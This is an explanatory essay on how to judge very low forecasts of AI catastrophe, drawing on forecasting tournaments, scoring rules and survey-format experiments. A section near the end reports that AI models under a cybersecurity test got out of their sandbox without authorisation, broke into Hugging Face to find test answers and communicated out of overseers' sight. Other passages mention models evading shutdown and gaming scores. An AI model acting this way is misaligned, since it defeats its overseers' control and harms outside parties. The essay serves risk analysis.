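| 99.9% | 5% | 1 in 19,600 |

With the same argument and the same confidence in it, the reviewer can reach a probability anywhere from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in a million, depending entirely on P(X|not A). That term is the hardest to estimate, and some critics think nobody can justify a number for it.

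It helps to ask what someone with all the other evidence would believe after learning that this argument fails. For AI-caused extinction by 2100, the reviewer could start from the medians of the 2022 tournament, which were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. If the argument has a 1% chance of failing, the overall risk is about 1 in 26,000 using the superforecasters' median and 1 in 3,300 using the experts'. Both medians may be too low for this purpose, because the forecasters had already heard most of the usual arguments for safety and had presumably given them some weight.

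P(X|not A) also depends on how the argument fails. Correcting an arithmetic error might raise the estimate from one in a million to one in 100,000. If the whole approach was mistaken, the argument gives no reason to think the risk is low. P(X|not A) is the average over such cases, weighted by how likely each is.

### Does this inflate every strange claim?

Anyone can doubt any argument by 1%, and that can be enough to raise a probability from one in a million to 1 in 2,000. This doesn't necessarily make every wild prediction worth worrying about. Ord and colleagues consider the claim that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They argue that because there is no plausible mechanism, the world seems just as likely to end if you don't drop it, so the expected losses from the two choices cancel.

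Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong raises the probability of a catastrophe substantially only when there are other reasons to take the catastrophe seriously. Otherwise P(X|not A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is wrong, may be tiny. If you discovered a mistake in your argument that dropping a pencil is harmless, you would still have no reason to expect it to end the world. If the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is one in a trillion, your doubt adds only one in 100 trillion to the probability.

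Forecasters who want to raise an estimate of AI risk have to defend a fallback estimate, such as 5%, with evidence that does not depend on the disputed argument. Those who want to keep the estimate at one in a million have to explain why the risk would be so low even without that argument. That is harder to explain for AI than for pencils, because researchers have described several ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and many informed people find at least one of them plausible.

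A related objection is *Pascal's mugging*, in which someone describes an outcome so terrible that even a minute probability of it seems to outweigh everything else. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. But a forecaster who puts the probability at one in a million is disputing those claims, so the reply works only after someone has shown that the higher estimates deserve some weight.

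Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. In their example, a reader would then give 90% weight to the report's estimate of one in a billion and 10% to the paper's adjusted estimate of one in a million. The combined estimate is about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the report's.

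### "Nothing like this has ever happened"

No technology has ever killed a tenth of humanity, and people have often predicted disasters that never came. It is sensible for forecasters to start from that record, and safer than starting from a vivid story. The cosmic-ray argument is this kind of reasoning at its best, because much the same collisions had already happened in nature an enormous number of times.

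The argument fails when the new case differs from the old ones in the respect that matters. People have not yet lived alongside AI systems that outperform them at nearly everything, so there is no record of how that goes. Even if we count every year since the release of ChatGPT as a fair trial, four years without a catastrophe rule out only an annual risk above about 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction also applies, because nobody would survive to record an extinction. The lack of precedents therefore justifies some scepticism, but it cannot support a probability like one in a million.

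### "Too many things would have to go wrong"

A scenario with many steps is less probable than any one of them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step from a dangerous AI system to extinction needs its own evidence. Showing that AI could cause serious harm does not show that the harm would spread, that attempts to stop it would fail, or that nobody would recover. People who worry about AI sometimes skip these steps, and sceptics are right to ask for evidence of each one.

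*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, develops the numerical version. It uses a well-known six-step model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who first put the risk at about 5% by 2070 and later raised it to about 10%. A survey for the essay asked 42 people interested in AI risk how probable each step was, assuming that AI able to match humans had been invented and that the earlier steps had happened:

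| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are initially much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI gets the chance to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| The damage grows until humanity permanently loses power | 57.0% |
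| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

The third step serves only to distinguish an AI system that is out of control from one that people misuse. None of the steps seems unlikely, yet multiplying their probabilities gives 18.7%. The average answer to the survey's direct question about the overall probability was 23.2%.

The essay goes further and gives a best estimate of 1.6%, because people are very unsure about each step and one low value makes the whole product low. As a simpler example, suppose there are three required steps, and each is equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%, independently of the others. The risk is then 0.9% or less in half of the possible cases, but averages 12.5% over all cases.

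This effect is real, and it explains how we could "probably" live in a low-risk world. But someone who has to decide now, without knowing which case is true, faces a probability of 12.5%. The essay recommends finding out which kind of world we live in and warns that even 1.6% is far from negligible. It also acknowledges that the reasoning holds only if every step is required.

One common mistake when multiplying steps is to treat dependent steps as independent. Suppose four safeguards would all have to fail before a catastrophe, and each has a 10% chance of failing. Multiplying gives a 0.01% chance that all four fail. But suppose there is a 10% chance of an intense race between AI companies, and each safeguard fails 82% of the time during a race and 2% of the time otherwise. Each still fails 10% of the time overall, but the chance that all four fail is now about 4.5%, or about 450 times the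 original estimate.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four layers of protection that a race could weaken in this way. Scientific limits might keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban research into making them so. Failing that, the systems might leave us alone because of the goals they have, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. With four layers, a forecaster who puts the overall risk at one in a million has to believe that each layer has only about a 3% chance of failing, even after all the earlier ones have failed. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on this model, Grossi (2025) argues that the relationships between the layers make doom more probable than it first appears.

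The remedy is to estimate each step assuming the earlier ones have happened. This is difficult because the forecaster has to imagine a world in which several reassuring expectations have failed, then work out what else would be true in it. Dependence between the steps can also lower the risk, since an early failure might frighten governments into action that makes later failures less likely.

The other mistake is to calculate one route and treat it as the total. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds up two routes to disaster after AI systems have taken over. On one route the AI has goals that conflict with ours. On the other its goals are good at first, but people cannot correct it when something goes wrong. Suppose that powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving and then a 20% chance of taking over. If there is a 10% chance of bad goals and, failing that, a 10% chance that people cannot correct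 the AI, the routes have these probabilities:

Bad goals: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1%

Good goals, but no correction: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.9%

A forecaster who considered only the first route would miss almost half the risk. A catastrophe could also begin with deliberate misuse, unsafe practices inside an organisation, or a gradual transfer of decisions to AI systems. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn that blocking one step lowers the risk only from routes that depend on that step. In experiments with fault trees, which are diagrams of how a system can fail, people have tended to underestimate the likelihood of failures left off the diagram.

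### "Killing everyone is extremely hard"

Several teams in the 2022 tournament argued that humans live almost everywhere, including deserts, remote islands and villages deep in the jungle, and that perhaps 10,000 belong to tribes with no outside contact. They argued that an AI system fighting for control would have little reason to hunt down people who posed no threat to it. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, likewise argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out humanity would not be easy, and he finds pandemics and nuclear war more tangible dangers.

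Forecasters should take this argument seriously, because anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why the last few thousand people would die.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI system that had already taken control would have unlimited time and could force some people to kill others, as rulers have done in past genocides. This weakens the argument considerably, but only if humans have already lost control, and the reply does not show how likely that is. It also matters less for a forecast with a deadline, because an AI system that can wait for thousands of years might not cause extinction by 2100.

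The argument is also narrower than people often assume, because remote villages may prevent extinction but not the death of 10% of humanity or a permanent loss of control over the future.

### "People would notice and stop it"

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. In one version, AI systems will need people to supply electricity and computer chips until the whole economy is automated, which is a long way off, and people could change course at many points before then. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't simply notice the danger and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried.

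The argument is appealing because people need to succeed at only one checkpoint and do not have to predict the exact danger. Governments and companies also tend to take a hazard more seriously once it has hurt someone.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the later checkpoints. They expect an AI system far more intelligent than humans to foresee a shutdown and copy itself elsewhere, or to become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would be ruinous. They are assuming a very capable system, so the checkpoints are more credible for weaker ones. The earlier checkpoint, refusing to build a dangerous system at all, requires people to recognise the danger in time and then agree to stop. They may not recognise it in time, because new abilities often surprise developers. In 2023, no leading AI company joined the six-month pause proposed in an open letter. That is some evidence against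 relying on cooperation, but the letter came before any disaster, and companies might respond differently after one.

The argument that society will respond to warnings fails if the warnings are absent, ambiguous or too late, or if rivals are afraid to stop first. A forecaster who relies on this argument should say what the warning would look like and who would have the authority to act on it. Society reacts to warnings because some people are watching for them, and fewer people will watch if everyone dismisses the danger because they expect others to respond.

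The last two grounds can fail for the same reason. If an AI system gained control without anyone noticing, people would miss their chance to stop it, and remote communities would lose much of their protection because the system would have plenty of time. A reviewer who trusts each ground at 90% might calculate a 1% chance that both fail, but that calculation assumes the two are independent. If they nearly always fail together, the chance is close to 10%.

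## What the record of low estimates shows

A reviewer who finds no flaw in the argument for a low estimate can still ask how often similar estimates have been wrong. No such record exists for estimates of human extinction, but the 2022 tournament also asked its participants about many ordinary events, and some of those questions now have answers.

### The tournament's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The 38 concerned nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. On four questions about AI test results, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

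| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast language models would improve, and the superforecasters were further off. Judging by the ratio between the two groups' probabilities, each of the four results alone favours the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of between two and four. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that is valid only if the results are independent, and the same advances in language models raised all four scores. The four results together probably favour the experts' view only a little more than one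 result does.

The participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and the experts 60 times as much. The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

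Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. Doubting dramatic predictions therefore worked well on much of the tournament. For AI, however, the two rules led to opposite predictions because test scores had been rising steeply. A forecaster who predicted no change would have missed all four results in the table. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

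The institute found that the most accurate forecasters did not agree about the long run, so a reviewer cannot simply adopt their estimates. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. These correlations use accuracy on all 38 questions, so there could still be a link between judging AI progress well and holding a particular view of AI risk.

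### Later forecasts of AI progress

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. Its panelists have continued to underestimate AI on some tests. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the score came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the four best earlier models had together already solved three.

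In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software tasks that AI systems would be able to complete 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Experts and superforecasters expected it to reach about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

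Other forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025. The survey's organiser, the AI Digest, recruited most of them through X and its own newsletter. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a test of machine-learning research, but guessed too high on a programming test and too low on a cybersecurity test.

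These respondents were unusually worried about AI. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the test scores about as well as those who expected it sooner, which weakens the case that worried people understand AI better. The respondents were much less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They predicted barely half of the revenue that three leading AI companies reached, and roughly three times as much public concern as pollsters found.

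A near-zero estimate can be reasonable and still go out of date quickly. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023), forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus estimated the chance that AI would settle one of these famous open questions in mathematics before July 2025. Their final estimate was 0.1%, and it didn't happen. Sixteen months after the deadline, Mother Jones reports, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The specialists in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) had given a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, but many of them probably expected it to take much longer than it did.

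The 0.1% estimate was for one deadline. Anyone who remembered it as "AI won't solve a Millennium Prize Problem" would have wrongly dismissed the possibility because of a sound forecast. People can easily make the same mistake with the superforecasters' estimate of one in a million for AI-caused extinction by 2030, which doesn't apply to 2040.

### Why scores barely test small probabilities

Even a long record of resolved questions tells us little about estimates near zero, because the usual scores hardly distinguish a good one from a bad one. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. Under the Brier score, the expected cost of this tenfold error, compared with saying 1%, is the square of the gap between the two numbers:

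(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

Someone who says 40% when the true chance is 50% loses 0.01, more than 120 times as much as on the first question. A forecaster who wants a good average score will therefore spend an afternoon on the second question before spending five minutes on the first.

The *log score* is harsher. It penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If the event occurs, the penalty is about 4.6 for a forecast of 1% and 6.9 for a forecast of 0.1%. If it doesn't occur, the lower forecast has a very slightly smaller penalty. The expected cost of saying 0.1% is then

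0.01 × ln(0.01 ÷ 0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.999) ≈ 0.014

That is still small, and nearly all of it comes from the rare cases when the event happens. The two scores differ most for a forecast of exactly zero. Such a forecast adds only 0.0001 to the expected penalty under the Brier score, but under the log score it carries a 1% chance of an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset.

Forecasters receive the score for what happened, not the expected score. If 38 unrelated questions, as many as the tournament has resolved, were each about an event with a true chance of 1%, there would be a 68% chance that none of the events happened. In that case, a forecaster who said 0.1% every time would score better than one who said 1%, under either rule. Even ten-to-one evidence for 0.1% over 1% would require about 254 such questions with no event.

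One of the tournament's remaining questions shows the same imbalance. The question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' forecast by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1.

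Good scores in forecasting tournaments show that a forecaster can tell a 30% chance from a 60% chance. A reviewer of a dismissed hypothesis needs to know whether the forecaster can tell one in a thousand from one in a million, and tournament scores are poor evidence of that.

### What one miss implies

An event that forecasters considered very unlikely is much more informative when it happens than when it doesn't. But how much should such an event lower our confidence in their other estimates?

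Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that when a certain forecaster says "2%", such events happen 2% of the time. The reviewer gives the other 20% to the possibility that the forecaster is badly overconfident and the events happen 20% of the time. Even before seeing any outcomes, the reviewer should read a "2%" from this forecaster as

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

Suppose the forecaster says 2% and the event happens. That outcome is ten times as probable if the forecaster is overconfident, so the odds of overconfidence rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of about 71%. The reviewer should then read the forecaster's next "2%" as about 15%.

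That calculation assumes that the reviewer has seen only one forecast. Suppose the forecaster had said "2%" about twenty unrelated events, and only one happened. If the true rate were 20%, it would be quite surprising for the other nineteen not to happen. Given all twenty outcomes, the probability that the forecaster is overconfident falls to about 5%, and the reviewer should read the next "2%" as roughly 3%.

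| Record of "2%" forecasts | How to read the next "2%" |
|---|---|
| None yet | 5.6% |
| One forecast, and the event happened | 15% |
| Twenty forecasts, no events | 2.1% |
| Twenty forecasts, one event | 2.9% |
| Twenty forecasts, two events | 9.1% |
| Twenty forecasts, three events | 18% |

The same miss can justify a fivefold difference in how we read someone's next forecast, depending on how many other forecasts they made, so reviewers should count misses against all of them. This is hard because when one of twenty events an expert called unlikely happens, a spectacular miss becomes a news story and people forget the nineteen events that didn't happen. Critics who look for an expert's worst prediction will find one, but they will learn almost nothing about the expert from it.

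Taken alone, the superforecasters' 2.3% estimate for the olympiad gold medal suggests reading their next low estimate as something like 15%. The tournament also included many unlikely events that did not happen, and counting those lowers the figure. But if the reviewer counts only the questions about AI tests, the superforecasters' record looks considerably worse, since all four results in the table exceeded their expectations. Reviewers should decide which past questions resemble the estimate they are checking before they look at the outcomes, because otherwise they can choose questions that give almost any answer they like.

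A miss is stronger evidence against a forecaster when the estimate was smaller. Suppose a reviewer is 99% sure that a forecaster's "one in a million" is accurate, and sees a 1% chance that such events really happen one time in a hundred. If the forecaster makes one such estimate and the event happens, the reviewer should become 99% sure that the true rate is one in a hundred, and should read the next "one in a million" as about 1%. Few people have made enough forecasts at this level for anyone to check them this way.

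### Forecasts of biological risk

Forecasts in biology have been both too low and too high. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology, and 22 top generalist forecasters, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate of the chance of this happening in 2028 was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

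Most participants expected AI to reach that standard after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. By the specialists' own reasoning, 0.3% was too low even before the study came out. Their estimate of the danger might have been sensible, but it depended on a wrong belief about current AI systems. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey made a similar mistake when they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical and biological risk during 2025.

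Solving written problems is not the same as handling cells and viruses, however. A nonprofit called Active Site tested this directly with 153 novices, who had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. A random half could use language models as well as the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results:

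| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time nearly everybody expected too much of AI. The superforecasters were the most accurate, and the virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were the least. Each group had about 75 people, and roughly four succeeded with language models and five without, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. But the median forecaster expected about 20 successes in the group with language models, which is hard to reconcile with the result.

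Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues showed the forecasters the results and asked them again how likely a large outbreak was in 2028. Of the 65 who answered, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change was small given how surprising the results were, but it was defensible. The experiment used models from the summer of 2025, and the forecasters expected later models to help more. A novice working alone is also only one way an outbreak could start.

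The specialists would seem complacent about AI to a reviewer who saw only the written test, and alarmist to one who saw only the laboratory experiment. Forecasters seem to have underestimated the knowledge of AI systems and overestimated how much it helps a beginner do laboratory work. Correcting the first error should raise the risk estimate, and correcting the second should lower it.

### Forecasts of faster AI research

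Many of the worst AI scenarios begin with AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to estimate the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress included both greater computing power and better algorithms. The specialists' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

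Fifteen months later, in November 2026, METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports the main measurement, which was that scores on a combined index of tests were rising 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain this, and attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

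METR's finding does not settle the 2025 forecasts, which were about a threefold speed-up over two years. It covers one company, roughly one year, and tasks with clear right answers. Still, progress is likely to double in speed before it triples, so forecasters who gave the threefold speed-up an 8% chance have a good reason to raise their estimates.

METR's finding contradicts other people's forecasts more directly. Zvi Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected progress in 2026 to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Greenblatt now considers that forecast seriously wrong. Mowshowitz was more surprised that others were surprised than by the finding itself, because Anthropic had published an estimate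 of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier.

How far Greenblatt's forecast fell short depends on evidence that outsiders can't fully check. The public report leaves out most of what METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that this makes METR's work harder to verify. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that an unusually large training run caused part of the rise in test scores, and that progress was really about 1.4 times as fast. By his estimate, Greenblatt's forecast was still too low, but not by much. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress on a similar measure.

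Greenblatt's earlier revisions show why forecasters should not extrapolate from their latest error. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered the probability of AI fully automating AI research before 2028, partly because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that had seemed plausible. Greenblatt raised the estimate again after several models in a row beat expectations, as Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes. Both revisions were reasonable given the evidence at the time. But a forecaster who keeps being surprised in the same direction should probably have made a larger revision after the first surprise.

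In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument missed the possibility that AI would substantially accelerate research before it could fully automate it. Six months later, METR found something very similar at Anthropic, where staff attributed a speed-up in research mainly to AI assistance, with people still in charge. A record made up only of numerical forecasts would not include this mistake, because the February argument omitted the possibility rather than assigning it a low probability.

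### Who foresaw the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Without being told to, the models got around the restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

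Whether anyone had foreseen the event depends on how we describe it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the models' ability to do this was no surprise. Several independent tests had already shown that leading models could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in real software. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that two leading models could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company's network, a task that would take human experts several days.

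There was also evidence that a model might try. When the AI Security Institute accidentally gave one an impossible task, the model tried to get into the system running the test. Researchers have known for about a decade that AI systems sometimes find ways to get a high score without doing the task properly. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May a team at OpenAI noticed models communicating with each other and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant the team's observation was.

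So different people had foreseen the ability, the motive and even the weak point. Epoch AI accepts that the exact details would have been hard to predict, but this is true of almost any accident and is a poor excuse for being unprepared. Each detailed story of how a model might escape a test and attack another company is very unlikely, but there are many such stories. Someone who considers them one by one can dismiss them all without asking how likely it is that at least one will come true. A better question for June 2026 would have been, "Will an AI system under test break into an outside organisation's computers this year?"

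The earlier warnings were test results and observations, not stated probabilities, so we cannot use them to score anybody. They are also easy to overrate in hindsight, because researchers publish many worrying test results and a fair assessment would have to count those that no incident has followed.

The incident is some evidence about the argument that people would notice a dangerous AI system and stop it. People did stop this one, after OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company ended the tests and locked away the model mainly responsible. But the alarm came eight days after the models first got into Hugging Face's servers, and almost two months after the first signs. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Such an incident is more likely if advanced AI will be hard to control than if it will be easy to control, so it should raise estimates of a catastrophe somewhat.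 But it would also be unsurprising if companies make serious security mistakes, discover them and recover, so the likelihood ratio cannot be very large.

### From missed progress to catastrophe

Most of the misses described so far concern what AI systems can do. They are indirect evidence that estimates of catastrophe are too low as well, though critics of low risk estimates often present them as proof. A forecaster who underestimated AI's progress may still have been right that this progress would not kill anyone.

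METR tested this connection in a 2025 survey. It asked about the speed-up itself and four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year. For each event, the superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% and the specialists' was above 18%. When METR had both groups assume that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast, they raised their estimates by similar proportions, so they remained about as far apart. Superforecasters thought that physical obstacles and human intervention would prevent the extreme events even if AI advanced very quickly. The medians could easily change with only 18 participants, but a disagreement this large is hard to attribute to chance.

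Even if METR's later finding persuaded those superforecasters that a threefold speed-up is coming, their estimates would therefore still be far below the specialists'. Changing their minds would take evidence about the obstacles. The failure of a safeguard they had relied on would be more relevant than another record on a mathematics test.

Two forecasters with the same estimate can need very different revisions after a surprise. Suppose that both put the chance of an AI catastrophe by some date at about 0.2%, and that both think it could happen only if AI acquires a certain ability:

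| | Chance that AI acquires the ability | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Second forecaster | 90% | 0.22% | 0.2% |

When a new model turns out to have the ability, the first forecaster has to raise the estimate tenfold, from 0.2% to 2%, while the second raises it only to 0.22%. Reviewers who know only the overall estimate cannot tell which revision is right, so they need the two parts separately. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament seem to have been between these two cases, since their median estimate for extinction rose a little more than fourfold when they assumed AI that could replace all human labour.

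A miss about progress might also be a reason to distrust the middle column of that table, depending on why the forecaster missed. Someone who gave the olympiad medal 2% because they had not heard about a new training method made a mistake about mathematics and computers, and may still be right about how governments respond to danger. Someone who gave it 2% because dramatic predictions about technology usually fail may have dismissed the catastrophe by the same rule, in which case the miss counts against both estimates. The tournament's participants wrote down their reasons as well as their numbers, so a reviewer can often find out why a forecaster missed.

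## Asking again and combining the answers

A reviewer who finds reason to doubt a low estimate can ask the forecasters to estimate again. The form of the question will affect their answers, and for very small probabilities it can matter more than anything the forecasters know.

### One group, two very different answers

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates to compare ordinary people with the participants in its 2022 tournament. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and asked them for probabilities as percentages. Their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both numbers fall between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'.

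The institute then asked the same group a different kind of question. It first gave them ten events with known probabilities. For example, a coin lands tails 1 time in 2, lightning kills about 1 person in 300,000 over a lifetime, and a random newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming US president. The institute then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1 in X chance" of each catastrophe.

| Median answer, by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Fall |
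|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The figure of 1 in 30 million is for extinction caused by AI, though some summaries give it as the figure for extinction from any cause. In a government's cost-benefit analysis, a 2% chance of losing 8 billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270.

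We can't assume that either answer is what people believe. Percentages usually describe fairly likely things, such as rain or an election result, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 2% because it looks small. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic, then put the chance at about 15%.

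The "1 in X" answers have the opposite problem, because the examples suggested which numbers were reasonable. When the institute repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant only that AI-caused extinction is about as unlikely as any event can be, in which case the number came from the institute's list. People may also have taken the second survey as a hint that their first answers were too high.

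The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which caused the fall. To find out, researchers would need four randomly chosen groups. Two would answer in percentages and two in "1 in X", and only one group in each pair would see the rare examples.

The median for AI changed little relative to the median for all extinction, from 40% of it in the first survey to 50% in the second. This comparison is rough because the medians for separate risks need not add up to the median for the total, but the respondents seem to have had a much steadier sense of how the risks compare than of how large any of them is.

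### Would experts do the same?

Karger said in September 2024 that the Forecasting Research Institute had not yet tried the second format on superforecasters or domain experts. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on its announcement of the tournament results, expects a smaller effect on them because most of the experts already had a view on these risks and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than the public. The tournament offers some support for this. The superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was one in a million, so many of them were clearly willing to give tiny probabilities without prompting.

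But a much smaller effect could still be large. If the new format divided the experts' median by 600 instead of 600,000, the median would fall from 3% to 0.005%. There is no particular reason to expect a fall that large, but nobody can rule it out without an experiment.

Examples can also make people more accurate. During the interview, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised the guess to one in 70,000. Karger put the correct figure at about one in 50,000. This is a single case, and Rodriguez had a sensible way to compare the two risks, since allergies to stings are fairly common and lightning deaths are not. It is much harder to compare the chance that AI ends humanity with the chance that lightning kills a particular person.

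The institute has been testing different formats on questions with known answers, in an experiment led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others. Karger hopes to start with deaths by lightning this year, then move to deaths by lightning in fifty years, and finally to risks that have no historical rate. The last step is the hardest to justify, because a format that helps people recall a known rate may not help them when there is no rate to recall.

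Avital Morris, writing with the institute, writes that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. A reviewer who reopens a dismissed hypothesis may get a higher estimate just by drawing attention to it. One way to check for this is to ask at the same time about a second unlikely disaster, preferably one that scientists understand well, such as a large asteroid impact. If the forecasters raise both estimates by the same factor, the increase probably has more to do with being asked than with AI.

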